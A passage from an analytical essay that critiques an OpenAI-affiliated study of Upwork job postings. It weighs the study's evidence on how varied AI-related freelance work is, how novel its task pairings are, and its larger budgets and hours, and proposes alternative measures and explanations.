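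It is harder to tell whether the other work also became more varied. Leaving out the chatbot cluster and recalculating the remaining shares gives an effective number of about 29 at the start and 44 at the end. But this calculation uses the cluster's yearly average shares, and the cluster was shrinking as a share of the total, so its actual share was probably higher than average in early 2023 and lower in late 2025. If its share was 23% and then 17%, the effective number for everything else would be about 38 in both periods. The monthly shares would settle this, but Chin and colleagues didn't publish them.

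### Slightly more tasks per posting

AI-related postings ask for 3.35 different tasks on average, 5% more than the 3.19 in other postings. They are less likely to ask for one or two tasks and more likely to ask for three or four. They are no more likely to ask for five or more, so a few very large projects can't explain the higher average.

Chin and colleagues conclude that AI-related work appears to take the form of "more complex, multi-component projects". Overlap between clusters is a simpler possible explanation. One of their examples, a posting that combines AI-generated video with video production, editing and motion graphics, may count towards up to four clusters, though the client might think of it as one video. An ordinary video job wouldn't also be counted in an AI cluster. If one in six AI-related postings gained an extra task this way, that would be enough to produce the gap.

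The averages are also not adjusted for the kind of work or the month of posting, as the study's budget comparisons are. AI-related postings might therefore ask for more tasks only because they are more common in fields where postings generally ask for more. In any case, 5% more tasks is far too small a difference to explain budgets that are 52% higher, unless the tasks are also bigger.

### Is AI spreading to more kinds of work?

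OpenAI's web page about the study has the heading "Clients are asking for AI in more kinds of work". The study uses more careful wording, calling the rise in the effective number "consistent with" AI becoming part of a wider range of economic activities. That is accurate, but the number can also rise without AI reaching any new kind of work. If AI-related postings went from 80% chatbots and 20% videos to 60% chatbots and 40% videos, the effective number would rise from about 1.5 to 1.9 with the same two kinds of work.

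The "AI-related" label may also have come to cover more kinds of postings. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), for example, uses data from the labour-market company Lightcast, which openly updates its list of AI skills every year. Chin and colleagues kept their task clusters fixed, but they don't say whether the same version of the classifier labelled the postings from 2023 and 2025. A newer model that applied "explicitly related" to AI more loosely would add more ordinary jobs to the group and make its tasks look more varied.

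Even with a fixed classifier, changes in how clients write may have affected which postings count as AI-related. A client who asked for "a product video" in 2023 might ask for "a product video, using AI tools where they help" in 2025. The second posting counts as AI-related, so its filming, editing and graphics work does too, although the client may want much the same video. Much of the work in AI-related postings is ordinary. By one of the study's definitions, about 60% of the task pairs in a sample of these postings contained no AI task.

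Teng Liu, who also co-wrote the study with OpenAI, and colleagues described the market similarly, writing that "new AI skills emerge as an overlay, not a replacement" while businesses keep paying for the same core work. An overlay still means that more clients are asking for AI by name, but it is weaker evidence that the work has changed.

Growth in the number of AI-related postings is a less likely explanation for the rise in the effective number. If every kind of AI work grew at the same rate, neither the shares nor the effective number would change. Very small samples can make work look more concentrated than it is, because they miss rare tasks. But this could explain the whole rise only if Upwork had just 13 or so AI-related postings a month in early 2023. Upwork almost certainly had far more than 13 a month, since Freelancer.com averaged about 29 generative-AI postings a day after ChatGPT's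 release, according to Zhu and colleagues.

Some of the spread is probably real. Upwork's earlier research on posting titles found that AI work was concentrated in technical fields in 2020 and 2021, and that non-technical AI jobs grew by 268% in 2023, according to *Upwork*, Shteriova's (2024) article for the review site Website Planet. More recently, Upwork reported that new contracts in generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, and that AI-augmented professional services grew by 72% in volume. Signed contracts are better evidence of demand than postings alone, though the count still depends on a classifier.

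A more direct test would track the percentage of postings labelled AI-related in each of the 64 subcategories each year. If AI were reaching more kinds of work, that percentage should have risen in many subcategories, including those in fields such as accounting and law. Upwork would also need to check a sample of postings from each year by hand to confirm that the label still meant the same thing.

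## Whether clients are combining tasks in new ways

AI-related postings ask for only slightly more tasks than others, but clients could still be combining tasks in new ways. To test this, Chin and colleagues checked how often clients had requested the same pairs of tasks before generative AI. AI-related postings contain more pairs that used to be uncommon. But most of those pairs include an AI task, and few clients wanted AI tasks a few years ago, so any pair containing one would have been uncommon. Pairs without an AI task are nearly as familiar in AI-related postings as in other postings.

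### Why jobs contain the tasks they do

Suppose a shop owner needs a website and the text to go on it. She can hire a designer and a writer, who will each do their part better, or she can hire one person to do both and explain what she wants only once. Economists explain the way tasks are grouped into jobs as the result of many such choices.

Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that people usually get more out of their time when they concentrate on a narrow range of skills. They thought the cost of coordinating specialists limits specialisation more often than the size of the market, which was the traditional explanation. Chin and colleagues also draw on a 1978 article by Sherwin Rosen about how the division of labour depends on how far one kind of worker can replace another. Rosen's earlier paper, *Labor Quality, the Demand for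 Skill, and Market Selection* (1977), analysed how to organise work when each class of worker is relatively better at different activities.

Three papers from 2026 apply these ideas to AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a series of steps. If AI can do several steps in a row, a person needs to check only the last one. A data scientist might have AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then check only the report. A firm may give AI a step that a person would do better, because bringing in a person halfway would interrupt the chain.

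In the model, the firm then divides the tasks into jobs. A worker's wage depends on all the skills the job requires, even though the worker uses only some of them at any moment. Splitting the job avoids paying for idle skills, but then one worker spends time handing the work over to the next. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three tasks, restated here in dollars. The first task takes one hour and requires skills worth $30 an hour. The second takes two hours at $10 an hour, and the third takes two hours at $20 an hour. Handing over the work takes three hours after the first task and half an hour after the second.

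If one person does the first two tasks, they earn $40 an hour for 3.5 hours, including the handover, for a total of $140. Someone else does the third task for $40, which brings the total cost to $180. The table compares this with the other possible arrangements. Its last two columns extend the example with invented figures for what AI might do. In one, AI does the first task, and checking the result requires skills worth $10 an hour. In the other, AI does the third task, and checking the result takes 15 minutes and requires skills worth $2.50 an hour.

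| Who does the tasks | Original example | AI does task 1 | AI does task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, one task each | $185 | **$105** | $146 |
| One person does 1 and 2, another does 3 | **$180** | $110 | $141 |
| One person does 1, another does 2 and 3 | $240 | $160 | $148 |
| One person does everything | $300 | $200 | **$138** |

When AI does the first task, the worker's time costs less, so the long handover does too, and the job becomes worth splitting. When AI does the third task, so little of that task is left that one person may as well do the whole job. Demirer and colleagues conclude that they can't predict from their model whether jobs will become broader or narrower, only what someone would have to measure to find out. They tested how AI fits into existing workflows and found that the steps people give it tend to be next to each other. They didn't test whether firms were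 dividing tasks among jobs differently, because they thought too little time had passed for such changes to appear in the data.

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, puts more weight on context, meaning what a worker has to know about the earlier work in order to continue it. In the model, the most expert task in a job sets its wage. A lawyer who also formats documents does the formatting at a lawyer's rate, but handing the formatting to an assistant means explaining what the document is for. A machine with a standard interface splits such a job because anyone can operate it, while one that requires the right context to operate tends to make the job broader. AI that only makes context easier to pass on, perhaps by summarising earlier work, can change the boundaries between jobs without automating any task. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans emphasised that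 a skill that once added nothing to a worker's wage can become the main thing an employer pays for.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes between jobs whose tasks are easy to separate, called weak bundles, and jobs whose tasks are not, called strong bundles. In a weak bundle, AI takes over one task and leaves the person with a narrower job. In a strong bundle, AI helps with some of the work, but the person still provides the whole service and keeps more of the revenue.

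In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano uses travel agents and accountants as examples. Booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's job, and travel agent employment is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The agents who remained moved towards planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Entering transactions in a ledger is also easy to separate from the rest of an accountant's job, but an accountant who signs an audit takes legal responsibility for it. Garicano expects tasks to be harder to separate when nobody can tell in advance which ones a customer will need, when doing one makes a person better at another, or when it is hard to tell whose part of the work caused a failure.

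These models describe employees better than freelancers. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) defines bundled tasks as ones that people can't trade outside a particular worker's relationship with a firm. On Upwork, clients can buy many tasks separately. For example, a client who wants a video edited and promoted can post two jobs. A client who puts both tasks in one posting may do so because finding and briefing a second freelancer isn't worth it.

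In all three models, AI can change which tasks go together, but none predicts that AI-related projects in particular will contain unfamiliar pairs of tasks. Such pairs would be consistent with the theory, but they also appear whenever a new kind of task enters the market, even if the reasons for combining tasks stay the same.

### How often clients used to request the same pairs

Chin and colleagues examined every pair of tasks in a posting, so a posting with four tasks contained six pairs. For each pair, they counted how many earlier postings had asked for both tasks. They call a pair historically uncommon if it appeared in 0 to 199 earlier postings, and established if it appeared in 200 or more. They then calculated the percentage of each current posting's pairs that were uncommon and averaged these percentages, so that each posting counted equally regardless of how many tasks it had.

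Uncommon pairs make up 8.4% of the pairs in AI-related postings and 2.4% in others. The relative difference is large, but more than nine in ten pairs in AI-related postings are still established. If every posting asked for exactly three tasks, at most about a quarter of AI-related postings and 7% of the others would contain an uncommon pair.

Chin and colleagues also found that AI-related postings account for 54% of the current appearances of uncommon pairs, but only 13% of the appearances of established ones.

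The 54% applies only to pairs that appear in at least 200 current postings. A pair that appeared in fewer than 200 earlier postings must therefore have become more common to be counted. AI-related postings probably contain a smaller share of all uncommon pairs. If about 12% of postings with at least two tasks are AI-related, as estimated earlier, the averages of 8.4% and 2.4% imply a share of about a third, which would put most uncommon pairs in postings that aren't AI-related.

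### The novelty score

A cutoff of 200 treats a pair with 199 earlier appearances as different from one with 201, and a pair with 201 as the same as one with 50,000. Chin and colleagues therefore also gave each posting a novelty score that depends on how common its pairs used to be:

Novelty score = −(sum of ln *p* for each pair) ÷ (number of pairs)

Here *p* is a pair's earlier prevalence, the share of earlier postings that asked for both tasks, counting only postings in which Upwork identified at least one task. The logarithm of *p* becomes more negative as *p* shrinks, so the minus sign gives rarer pairs a higher score.

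For example, a client might want video editing, motion graphics and a social-media campaign. Suppose there were 1 million earlier postings, and the three pairs appeared in them as follows:

| Pair | Earlier postings with both tasks | Prevalence (*p*) | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing and motion graphics | 10,000 | 1% | 4.61 |
| Editing and campaign | 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.91 |
| Motion graphics and campaign | 100 | 0.01% | 9.21 |

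The posting's score is 6.91, the average of the last column. A posting in which every pair had a prevalence of 0.1% would get the same score, because 0.1% is the geometric mean of the three prevalences (the cube root of their product).

The score leaves out pairs that appeared in fewer than 20 earlier postings, because Upwork's table of earlier pairs doesn't include them. For example, if motion graphics and campaigns had appeared together in only 10 earlier postings, the score would be the average of the other two pairs, 5.76. The project would contain a newer combination but get a lower novelty score. The score may therefore miss some of the newest work.

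The analysis of novelty scores leaves out postings without any pair that meets this minimum, but there seem to be very few of them. It covers 104,030 postings, while the comparison of uncommon pairs covers 104,066. If both started from the same sample, which seems likely given how close the totals are, at most 36 postings, or about one in 2,900, were left out. Nearly every posting with several tasks would then have included at least one pair that clients had already requested 20 times or more.

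### What the regression found

Chin and colleagues used a regression to compare the scores of AI-related postings with those of other postings from the same work subcategory and month that asked for a similar number of tasks. A regression is a statistical method that estimates the difference between two groups while holding other characteristics constant.

Among postings with two or three tasks, a typical pair of tasks in an AI-related posting had appeared about 40% less often in earlier postings than a typical pair in other postings. The gap was smaller for postings with more tasks.

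A 40% gap is modest on a scale where one pair can easily have been a hundred times as common as another. The study doesn't report how much novelty scores vary among ordinary postings, which would help in judging the gap.

The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the published margins of error are probably too narrow. The regression treats every posting as independent, so if one client advertises the same AI video job 20 times, those postings count as 20 separate pieces of evidence. With more than 100,000 postings, even small differences can be statistically significant.

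The result also depends on the type of AI work. In generative AI and creative production, task pairs had previously been about 60% less common than those in comparable postings without AI. The gaps were smaller but still statistically significant for AI strategy and AI integration. They were also significant for infrastructure and for training and labelling. AI-augmented professional services and non-AI work for AI companies were close to ordinary postings.

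This last group is a useful check because its postings needn't contain any AI task. If AI companies tended to post unusual projects in general, their non-AI work should also contain unusual pairs of tasks, but it contains few. Clients who want market research done with AI tools also seem to combine tasks much as other clients do.

The figure for creative work may be high partly because the task clusters overlap. A single AI-generated video can count as two tasks, and few clients could have requested that combination before AI video tools existed.

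### New tasks or new combinations?

The overlap in creative work is part of a wider problem. A posting is labeled AI-related because the client asks for AI, so these postings tend to contain AI tasks. If a task used to be rare, every pair of tasks that includes it was at least as rare. AI-related postings could therefore look novel even if clients' reasons for combining tasks have not changed.

The regression doesn't solve this problem, because it compares postings of similar size from the same field, not postings with the same tasks. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects both which tasks clients choose and how they combine them.

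In an appendix, the researchers separate AI tasks from traditional ones in two ways. Under the first, a task cluster counts as AI if at least half of its labels are on a list of 141 AI task labels that they compiled. Under the second, a cluster counts as AI if at least 20% of the current postings that contain it are AI-related. The table shows the results of both methods for AI-related postings.

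| Pair in an AI-related posting | Share of all pairs (list) | Of these, uncommon | Share of all pairs (20% rule) | Of these, uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two traditional tasks | 60.1% | 3.4% | 49.8% | 2.2% |
| One AI task and one traditional | 32.8% | 12.1% | 26.8% | 16.0% |
| Two AI tasks | 7.2% | 15.7% | 23.4% | 7.3% |

Most uncommon pairs in AI-related postings include at least one AI task, about 72% when the list is used to identify AI tasks and 85% when the 20% rule is used. Of the pairs in which both tasks are traditional, only 3.4% are uncommon using the list and 2.2% using the 20% rule, compared with an average of 2.4% in postings that aren't AI-related.

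That comparison is approximate, because the 2.4% weights every posting equally, while the table weights every pair equally, so postings with many tasks count for more. Counting pairs equally lowers the overall figure for AI-related postings from 8.4% to 7.1%. If it lowered the figure for other postings proportionally, the 2.4% would become about 2.0%. The gap between the two groups would then be about 5 percentage points for all pairs and 0.2 to 1.4 points for pairs of traditional tasks, so AI tasks would account for roughly three-quarters to nearly all of the difference.

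The 20% rule for identifying AI tasks is loose, because around 12% of postings with several tasks are AI-related anyway. An ordinary task that is somewhat popular with AI clients can count as an AI task, which removes some unusual combinations of ordinary tasks from the first row. The list may leave out some real AI tasks, which would leave some AI combinations among the traditional pairs. The best figure for traditional pairs is therefore probably between 2.2% and 3.4%.

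Chin and colleagues largely agree in the appendix, where they warn against reading the results as evidence that AI has broadly caused traditional tasks to recombine with one another. OpenAI is less careful on its web page, where a heading says clients are "combining tasks in new ways".

Still, the label doesn't fully explain these projects. Some AI tasks are not new, and even among pairs of one AI task and one traditional task, 84% to 88% are established. These mixed pairs make up between a quarter and a third of all pairs in AI-related postings, so clients often want AI and ordinary work in the same project. Someone who needs an AI-generated video could make the clips herself and hire only an editor, or hire two freelancers. Clients who ask one freelancer for both may be trying to avoid a handover, as the theory suggests. Testing this would require knowing how many clients split the same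 work between two postings.

### A low bar for familiar tasks

In 98.6% of the uncommon task pairs in AI-related postings, each task had appeared in at least 200 earlier postings. This is the study's main evidence against the possibility that the tasks themselves are new. Chin and colleagues take it to mean that uncommon pairs often join tasks that clients had requested before, but seldom together.

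The figure shows that these pairs don't consist mainly of brand-new tasks. But 200 postings is a low threshold, because a pair must also appear in 200 postings to count as established. Two tasks that each appeared in exactly 200 earlier postings could form an established pair only if every posting that included one also included the other. If each had appeared in 1,000 postings, at least a fifth of the postings with one task would have had to include the other.

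Two fairly popular tasks can still count as an uncommon pair. Upwork has more than 400 task clusters, and an average posting asks for about 3.2 of them, so a cluster of average popularity appears in just under 0.8% of postings, or about 8,000 in a million earlier postings. If clients combined tasks at random, two such clusters would appear together in only about 64 postings (0.8% of 8,000), few enough to count as uncommon. In practice, tasks from the same field appear together much more often than that, and tasks from different fields less often.

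A more useful figure would be the typical number of earlier postings for each task in an uncommon pair. If it is 300, the pairs mostly involve rare tasks that have become popular. If it is 30,000, clients had many chances to combine the tasks but seldom did, which would be better evidence that they are now organising work differently.

### When was "pre-AI"?

The 200-posting cutoff is also hard to interpret without knowing how many earlier postings there were, and the study doesn't say which years its "pre-AI" period covers. The period probably ended around the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, since several of the study's other comparisons start in 2023, but it could have lasted one year or many.

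In the example above, two clusters of average popularity would appear together 64 times in a million postings. In 5 million postings, they would appear together about 320 times and count as established, even though clients would be no more likely to combine them. Both posting totals are plausible for a marketplace of Upwork's size.

The novelty score is based on proportions, so using a longer period of earlier postings doesn't automatically raise or lower it, but it could make a recent combination look rarer than it was. Suppose clients started requesting short phone videos and influencer campaigns together in 2021, and by 2022 the pair appeared in 0.5% of postings. Its average prevalence over ten years in which it was mostly absent might be below 0.1%. A posting from 2025 would then get a high score for a combination that was already well known before ChatGPT. Publishing the dates and the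 total number of earlier postings would resolve much of this uncertainty without revealing anything about individual clients.

### Adjusting for how common each task is

A better measure would compare how often two tasks appear together with how often they would do so by chance. Researchers call one such measure pointwise mutual information:

Pointwise mutual information = ln (share of postings with both tasks ÷ (share with the first × share with the second))

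A score of zero means the tasks appear together as often as chance would predict, and a positive score means they appear together more often. In the following invented example, AI-generated video has become 20 times as popular, while demand for video editing hasn't changed.

| | Before generative AI | Now |
|---|---|---|
| All postings | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Postings with AI-generated video | 500 | 10,000 |
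| Postings with video editing | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Postings with both, if combined at random | 25 | 500 |
| Actual postings with both | 100 | 2,000 |
| Pointwise mutual information | ln 4 = 1.39 | ln 4 = 1.39 |

One in five clients who wanted AI-generated video also wanted editing, before and after. The way they combine the two tasks hasn't changed, and neither has the adjusted score. But the pair had appeared only 100 times in the earlier period, so the study's method would count all 2,000 of today's appearances as historically uncommon. If half of the clients for AI-generated video now wanted editing too, the adjusted score would rise to ln 10, or 2.30, which would be a sign of real rebundling.

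*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) applies this kind of adjustment to data from 750 million Chinese job advertisements. It ranks pairs of tasks partly by how much their pointwise mutual information has grown. The ranking also considers how common each pair is now, how rare it was at the start, how fast it has grown, and whether it has spread to more occupations. Between late 2023 and early 2026, the fastest-emerging pairs joined technical work, such as fixing software or operating equipment, to coordination, documentation or compliance. The analysis is exploratory and doesn't show that AI caused the change.

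Upwork could make a similar calculation with the counts it already has, but the results would be unreliable for very rare pairs. If two tasks are expected to appear together by chance in only 0.1 postings, a single posting with both makes the pair look ten times as common as expected. Pairs of traditional tasks would be the most interesting to check, since most have enough earlier postings for a stable estimate.

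### What a change over time would look like

Even an adjusted score would need a baseline for normal change, because clients' needs change every year and some current pairs will always have been uncommon a few years earlier. The study compares AI-related postings with other current postings, so it can show that the two differ, but not whether clients as a whole combine tasks in new ways more often than they used to. One way to find out would be to calculate the percentage of pairs in, say, 2019 postings that had been uncommon in the years before, and see whether it was lower than today's.

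*Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) followed the tasks of American occupations over four decades and found that occupations increasingly shared tasks once limited to a few, a trend that began before generative AI. The study covers occupations, not freelance projects, but it is a reason not to credit AI with every new combination of tasks.

Earlier technologies could also provide a comparison. Upwork has a subcategory for blockchain, NFTs and cryptocurrency, which were new to most clients not long ago. If blockchain postings from 2021 contained as many previously uncommon pairs as AI-related postings do now, the pattern would seem to come with any new technology. If they contained far fewer, AI would look more unusual.

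Another kind of rebundling, in which AI takes a task out of a job, would barely show up in these figures because the study looks for tasks that clients have started to combine. Garicano and colleagues predict that this happens in weak bundles and leaves a narrower job. Suppose a client used to hire one freelancer to write a script, film a video and edit it. She now writes the script with ChatGPT and posts a job for filming and editing. ChatGPT has changed what she buys, but the new posting doesn't mention AI, so it belongs to the comparison group. The posting also contains only one pair of tasks, a familiar one, where the old job had three pairs.

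## Larger budgets, more hours and nearly the same hourly rate

AI-related projects have much larger budgets and take many more hours than other projects, at nearly the same hourly rate. The larger budgets therefore seem to come from clients buying more work rather than paying more per hour. Budgets and hours measure a project's size better than the list of tasks in its posting, since a client who asks for video editing may want one clip or fifty. It is harder to tell whether AI is the reason for the difference, because AI-related projects may also come from different clients or involve different work.

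### Three comparisons

Chin and colleagues compared fixed-price and hourly postings separately, then looked at how many hours freelancers logged on the hourly jobs that clients filled.

| Measure | Postings included | AI-related postings compared with others in the same subcategory and month |
|---|---|---|
| Posted budget | Fixed-price postings | about 52% higher |
| Posted hourly rate | Hourly postings | about 1.5% higher |
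| Hours in the first 90 days | Hourly postings that led to a hire and at least some recorded hours | about 41% more |

The gap was about 70% for budgets and 9% for hourly rates before adjusting for the kind of work and the month. The postings come from the study's "current period", which ends in April 2026 but has no stated start. When a client gave a range of hourly rates, such as $25 to $35, the authors used the midpoint. They also dropped the top 1% of posted prices to keep a few very large offers from distorting the averages.

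The hourly results probably apply to a minority of jobs. On the large freelance platform examined in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), clients posted fixed-price jobs 2.7 times as often as hourly ones between 2021 and 2024. If Upwork is similar, about a quarter of its postings are hourly.

The study's introduction lists higher hourly rates among the findings, "even within narrowly defined work categories", but a later section calls the gap "negligible". The later description is better, because a 1.5% gap on a $30 rate is 45 cents. The summary at the top of OpenAI's web page mentions the larger budgets but not the hourly rates.

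### What the adjustment does

AI-related work may be more common in fields with larger budgets, which would widen the unadjusted gap. Suppose ordinary web development jobs have budgets of $1,000 and AI-related ones $1,500, while ordinary writing jobs have budgets of $100 and AI-related ones $150. The gap is 50% in both fields. But if 80 of 100 AI-related postings are for web development, and only 50 of 100 ordinary postings are, the average budget is $1,230 for AI-related jobs and $550 for ordinary ones, a gap of 124%. The regression gives each field and each month its own baseline and estimates the gap that remains, which would be 50% in this example.

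A field where nearly every posting involves AI, as is presumably true of AI Apps & Integration, has little influence on the result because it contains few ordinary postings for comparison. The 52% must come mostly from fields where clients post both kinds of job, such as video or web development. But those fields are broad, and the regression treats trimming a clip and producing an animated advertisement as the same kind of work because both fall under Video & Animation.

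It would be natural to read the fall from 70% to 52% as the part of the gap that field and month explain. But the two figures also use different averages. The 70% compares arithmetic means, in which large budgets count heavily. The 52% comes from the logarithms of the budgets, which amounts to comparing geometric means. The choice can matter a lot, as in this invented example with three jobs of each kind, all from the same field and month:

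| | Budgets | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary jobs | $200, $400, $800 | $467 | $400 |
| AI-related jobs | $200, $600, $1,800 | $867 | $600 |
| Gap | | 86% | 50% |

The gap shrinks from 86% to 50% without any adjustment because the AI-related budgets are more spread out. A much smaller difference in spread could explain the whole fall in the study, leaving none of it to be explained by field and month. If budgets are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and ordinary ones have a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log scale, AI-related ones would need a standard deviation of only about 1.57.

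Hourly rates vary much less than budgets, so the choice of average should affect them less. If the logarithms of ordinary rates had a standard deviation of 0.6, those of AI-related rates would need one of about 0.71 for the choice of average alone to explain the fall from 9% to 1.5%. That is a big difference in spread, so field and month probably explain most of the fall. Chin and colleagues could settle both questions by publishing the gaps in logarithms without adjusting for field and month.

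### The price of an hour and the number of hours

A client's spending on an hourly contract is the rate multiplied by the hours. If an ordinary contract pays $30 an hour and takes 40 hours in its first 90 days, the client spends $1,200. An AI-related contract with a 1.5% higher rate and 41% more hours would pay $30.45 an hour for 56.4 hours, or about $1,717, which is 43% more. The higher rate alone would add $18, and the extra hours alone would add $492.

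This is only an illustration, because the rates are those offered in all hourly postings, while the hours come only from filled jobs. If AI-related jobs often go unfilled at the posted rates, the ones that are filled may pay considerably more than the midpoint.

The 43% is also measured per contract, not per posting. If clients filled AI-related postings 30% less often than others, average spending per posting would be about the same for both. The hours count leaves out contracts with no recorded hours, so it would miss AI projects that clients dropped right after starting them.

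The 90-day limit could distort the comparison in either direction. A freelancer who builds a chatbot in 60 hours and then leaves works twice as many hours within the 90 days as one who maintains a website for 10 hours a month. But after a year, the second has worked 120 hours, twice as many as the first.

Still, the fixed-price and hourly results are consistent. If fixed-price AI projects also took 41% more hours at a 1.5% higher rate, their budgets would be 43% higher, close to the actual 52%. Nobody records hours on most fixed-price jobs, so this is a guess, and freelancers may even earn less per hour on the AI projects. For example, a $760 job that takes 35 hours has a 52% higher budget than a $500 job that takes 20, but it pays less per hour.

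Demand for AI work can be strong even when the gap in rates is small. If many freelancers can do the work, extra demand increases hours rather than rates. Upwork counted about 80,000 AI specialists on its marketplace in 2025, and many other freelancers can use AI tools in their own field. Chin and colleagues see a parallel in recent research on employees, which they say found that AI affects hiring more than wages.

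### Budgets and bids on Freelancer.com

AI-related jobs also have larger budgets on at least one other marketplace. Zhu and colleagues collected 1.8 million Freelancer.com postings from January 2022 to April 2024 and compared generative-AI jobs with all others after ChatGPT's launch. The median minimum budget was 1.42 times as high for generative-AI jobs. These jobs also attracted 1.88 times as many bids, and the prices freelancers bid were 1.67 times as high.

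Zhu and colleagues conclude that generative-AI jobs often offer "better salaries", but their data can't separate better pay from more work. The minimum budget is the lowest amount a freelancer may bid for the whole job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also uses data from Freelancer.com, treats it as a measure of a job's size. Most jobs on the site have a fixed budget, so a freelancer may bid more because they expect to work longer.

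The comparison also doesn't adjust for the kind of work. About 69% of the generative-AI postings were at least partly for IT and software. Among jobs that involved ChatGPT, the average minimum budget was 3.82 times as high for building it into software as for generating content. Budgets seem to depend much more on what a client wants done with AI than on whether the job involves AI. The content jobs drew a median of 45 bids, compared with 23 for the software jobs.

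Zhu and colleagues think ChatGPT jobs appeared in fields that already paid well. Their evidence is that before ChatGPT came out, the skills that clients later requested in ChatGPT jobs had about twice the average daily minimum budget of other skills. But on another of their measures, the median budget over all postings for a skill, the same skills had budgets about 8% lower. The daily figures may be misleading, since clients typically posted fewer than two jobs a day for each of the other skills, and days with no postings could pull the average down. Existing differences between fields may explain some of the 42% gap, but this evidence can't show how much.

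Despite these problems, the finding supports the one from Upwork. Zhu and colleagues also found larger budgets, although they used a different marketplace and identified AI jobs with keywords instead of a language model. Neither result shows why the budgets are larger.

### The rebound explanation

Chin and colleagues suggest that clients ask for more when AI makes work cheaper. A client who can quickly get a new version of an advertisement may try several, or pay for extra time to improve the best one. Clients may also make one freelancer responsible for more tasks.

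The authors compare the first idea to the rebound effect in energy use. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because people would find more uses for cheaper power.

Freelancers work more hours in total only if the rebound more than offsets the time AI saves. Suppose AI cuts the time needed for one version of a video from 10 hours to 5. A client who now orders two versions buys the same 10 hours as before. To buy 41% more hours, the client would have to order about 2.8 times as much video as before. Energy economists call a rebound large enough to increase total use "backfire."

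That could happen with advertising videos, because a company can test many versions and keep the one that sells best. It is less likely for a company that needs one contract translated. The study doesn't report budgets or hours for separate types of AI work, so it doesn't show whether the gap is largest where clients can most easily use more output.

The rebound also may not easily explain why AI-related projects are bigger than the rest, because many freelancers use AI on jobs whose postings never mention it. On the rival marketplace Fiverr, 76% of freelancers use AI tools, according to Huxiu. If AI makes ordinary projects cheaper too, they should also grow.

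Upwork's *Future Workforce Index 2026* reports that freelancers earned 13% less per contract for generative AI and creative production than a year before, even as the number of new contracts rose by the 90% mentioned earlier. Together, these figures imply that total earnings from such work grew by about 65%. This looks like a rebound in the number of projects, with the average project becoming smaller or cheaper. AI-related projects could still be bigger than ordinary ones, but one would not expect earnings per contract to fall if lower costs were making each creative project more ambitious.

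To test the explanation, Upwork would need to measure output as well as hours. It could count the versions, revisions and finished pieces a client received, and compare similar projects from before and after the client started asking for AI.

### Other reasons for bigger projects

Clients who post more AI-related jobs may have larger budgets for all their jobs. Suppose a start-up posts eight AI-related jobs and two others, all at $2,000, while a shop posts one AI-related job and nine others, all at $500. The average budget is $1,833 for AI-related jobs and $773 for the rest, although neither client pays extra for AI.

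There is some evidence that clients who want AI work differ from other clients. Zhu and colleagues found that employers on Freelancer.com who had posted a generative-AI job had received bids from about 627 freelancers on average, compared with 175 for other employers. Part of this gap is expected, because an employer who posts more jobs has more chances to post one that involves AI. But it also suggests that a small number of busy employers account for much of the AI work.

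Comparing postings by the same client would remove this problem, and the gap in the example would fall to zero. Upwork knows which client wrote each posting, so it could easily add this comparison to the regression. Any gap that remained would be much better evidence that AI-related projects are themselves bigger, though a client might still use AI mainly for its most important projects.

AI clients' larger budgets are better explained by larger projects than by clients being richer and less careful with money. Richer, less careful clients would probably also offer more per hour, but the hourly rates are nearly equal.

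AI-related jobs may have larger budgets because they require more skill than other jobs in the same subcategory. Huxiu reports that nearly half of the AI-related IT and networking projects on Upwork ask for expert-level experience, but it doesn't give the figure for comparable projects without AI. Experts usually charge more, so if difficulty were the main reason for the larger budgets, hourly rates should differ by more than 1.5%. Competition between freelancers could be holding the rates down, though. Comparing postings that ask for the same level of experience would help separate the effect of a job's difficulty from the effect of its size.

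Clients who know enough about AI to ask for it may do small jobs themselves. They can produce a short prompt or a single image in a few minutes, and would turn to Upwork only for something bigger. The average AI-related project on Upwork would then be large because clients don't post the small ones, even if no project has grown.

Something similar may have happened in ordinary freelance work. In research covered by The Decoder, client budgets for jobs that AI could easily automate rose by 5.71% after ChatGPT's launch, while the number of postings fell. Losing small jobs would produce both changes. Comparing the full range of budgets on Upwork could show whether this happened there. If AI-related postings include few small jobs but their large jobs have budgets similar to those of other large jobs, the missing small jobs are the likely reason for the larger budgets. If budgets are higher throughout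 the range, the projects are probably bigger.

Freelancers may take longer on AI projects without producing more. Getting a usable clip from a video model can take many attempts, and finding out why a chatbot gives wrong answers can take days. That would add hours to hourly contracts, but it would raise fixed budgets only if clients expected the extra time when they wrote the posting. Slower work is therefore a better explanation for the extra hours (41%) than for the larger fixed budgets (52%).

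Some of the gap may come from budgets that clients never pay. A client who plans to settle the price later can enter a token amount, and such entries have a large effect when budgets are compared in logarithms. Suppose 5% of ordinary postings for $500 jobs have a budget of $5, while AI-related postings have no token budgets. That alone would make AI-related budgets look 26% higher, about half of the gap in the study. Clients may also be too optimistic about AI projects and offer large sums for work they later abandon.

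Unpaid budgets could exaggerate the 52% gap, but they can't explain why freelancers on hourly contracts work longer. Those hours come from real contracts and show a gap of similar size, which is reassuring. Upwork's payment records would show what clients finally paid on fixed-price jobs, the figure that matters most to freelancers.

More than one of these explanations could be true. Different clients and missing small jobs seem the most serious, because either could produce larger budgets, longer contracts and similar hourly rates together.

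### Upwork's claims of a 34% or 40% premium

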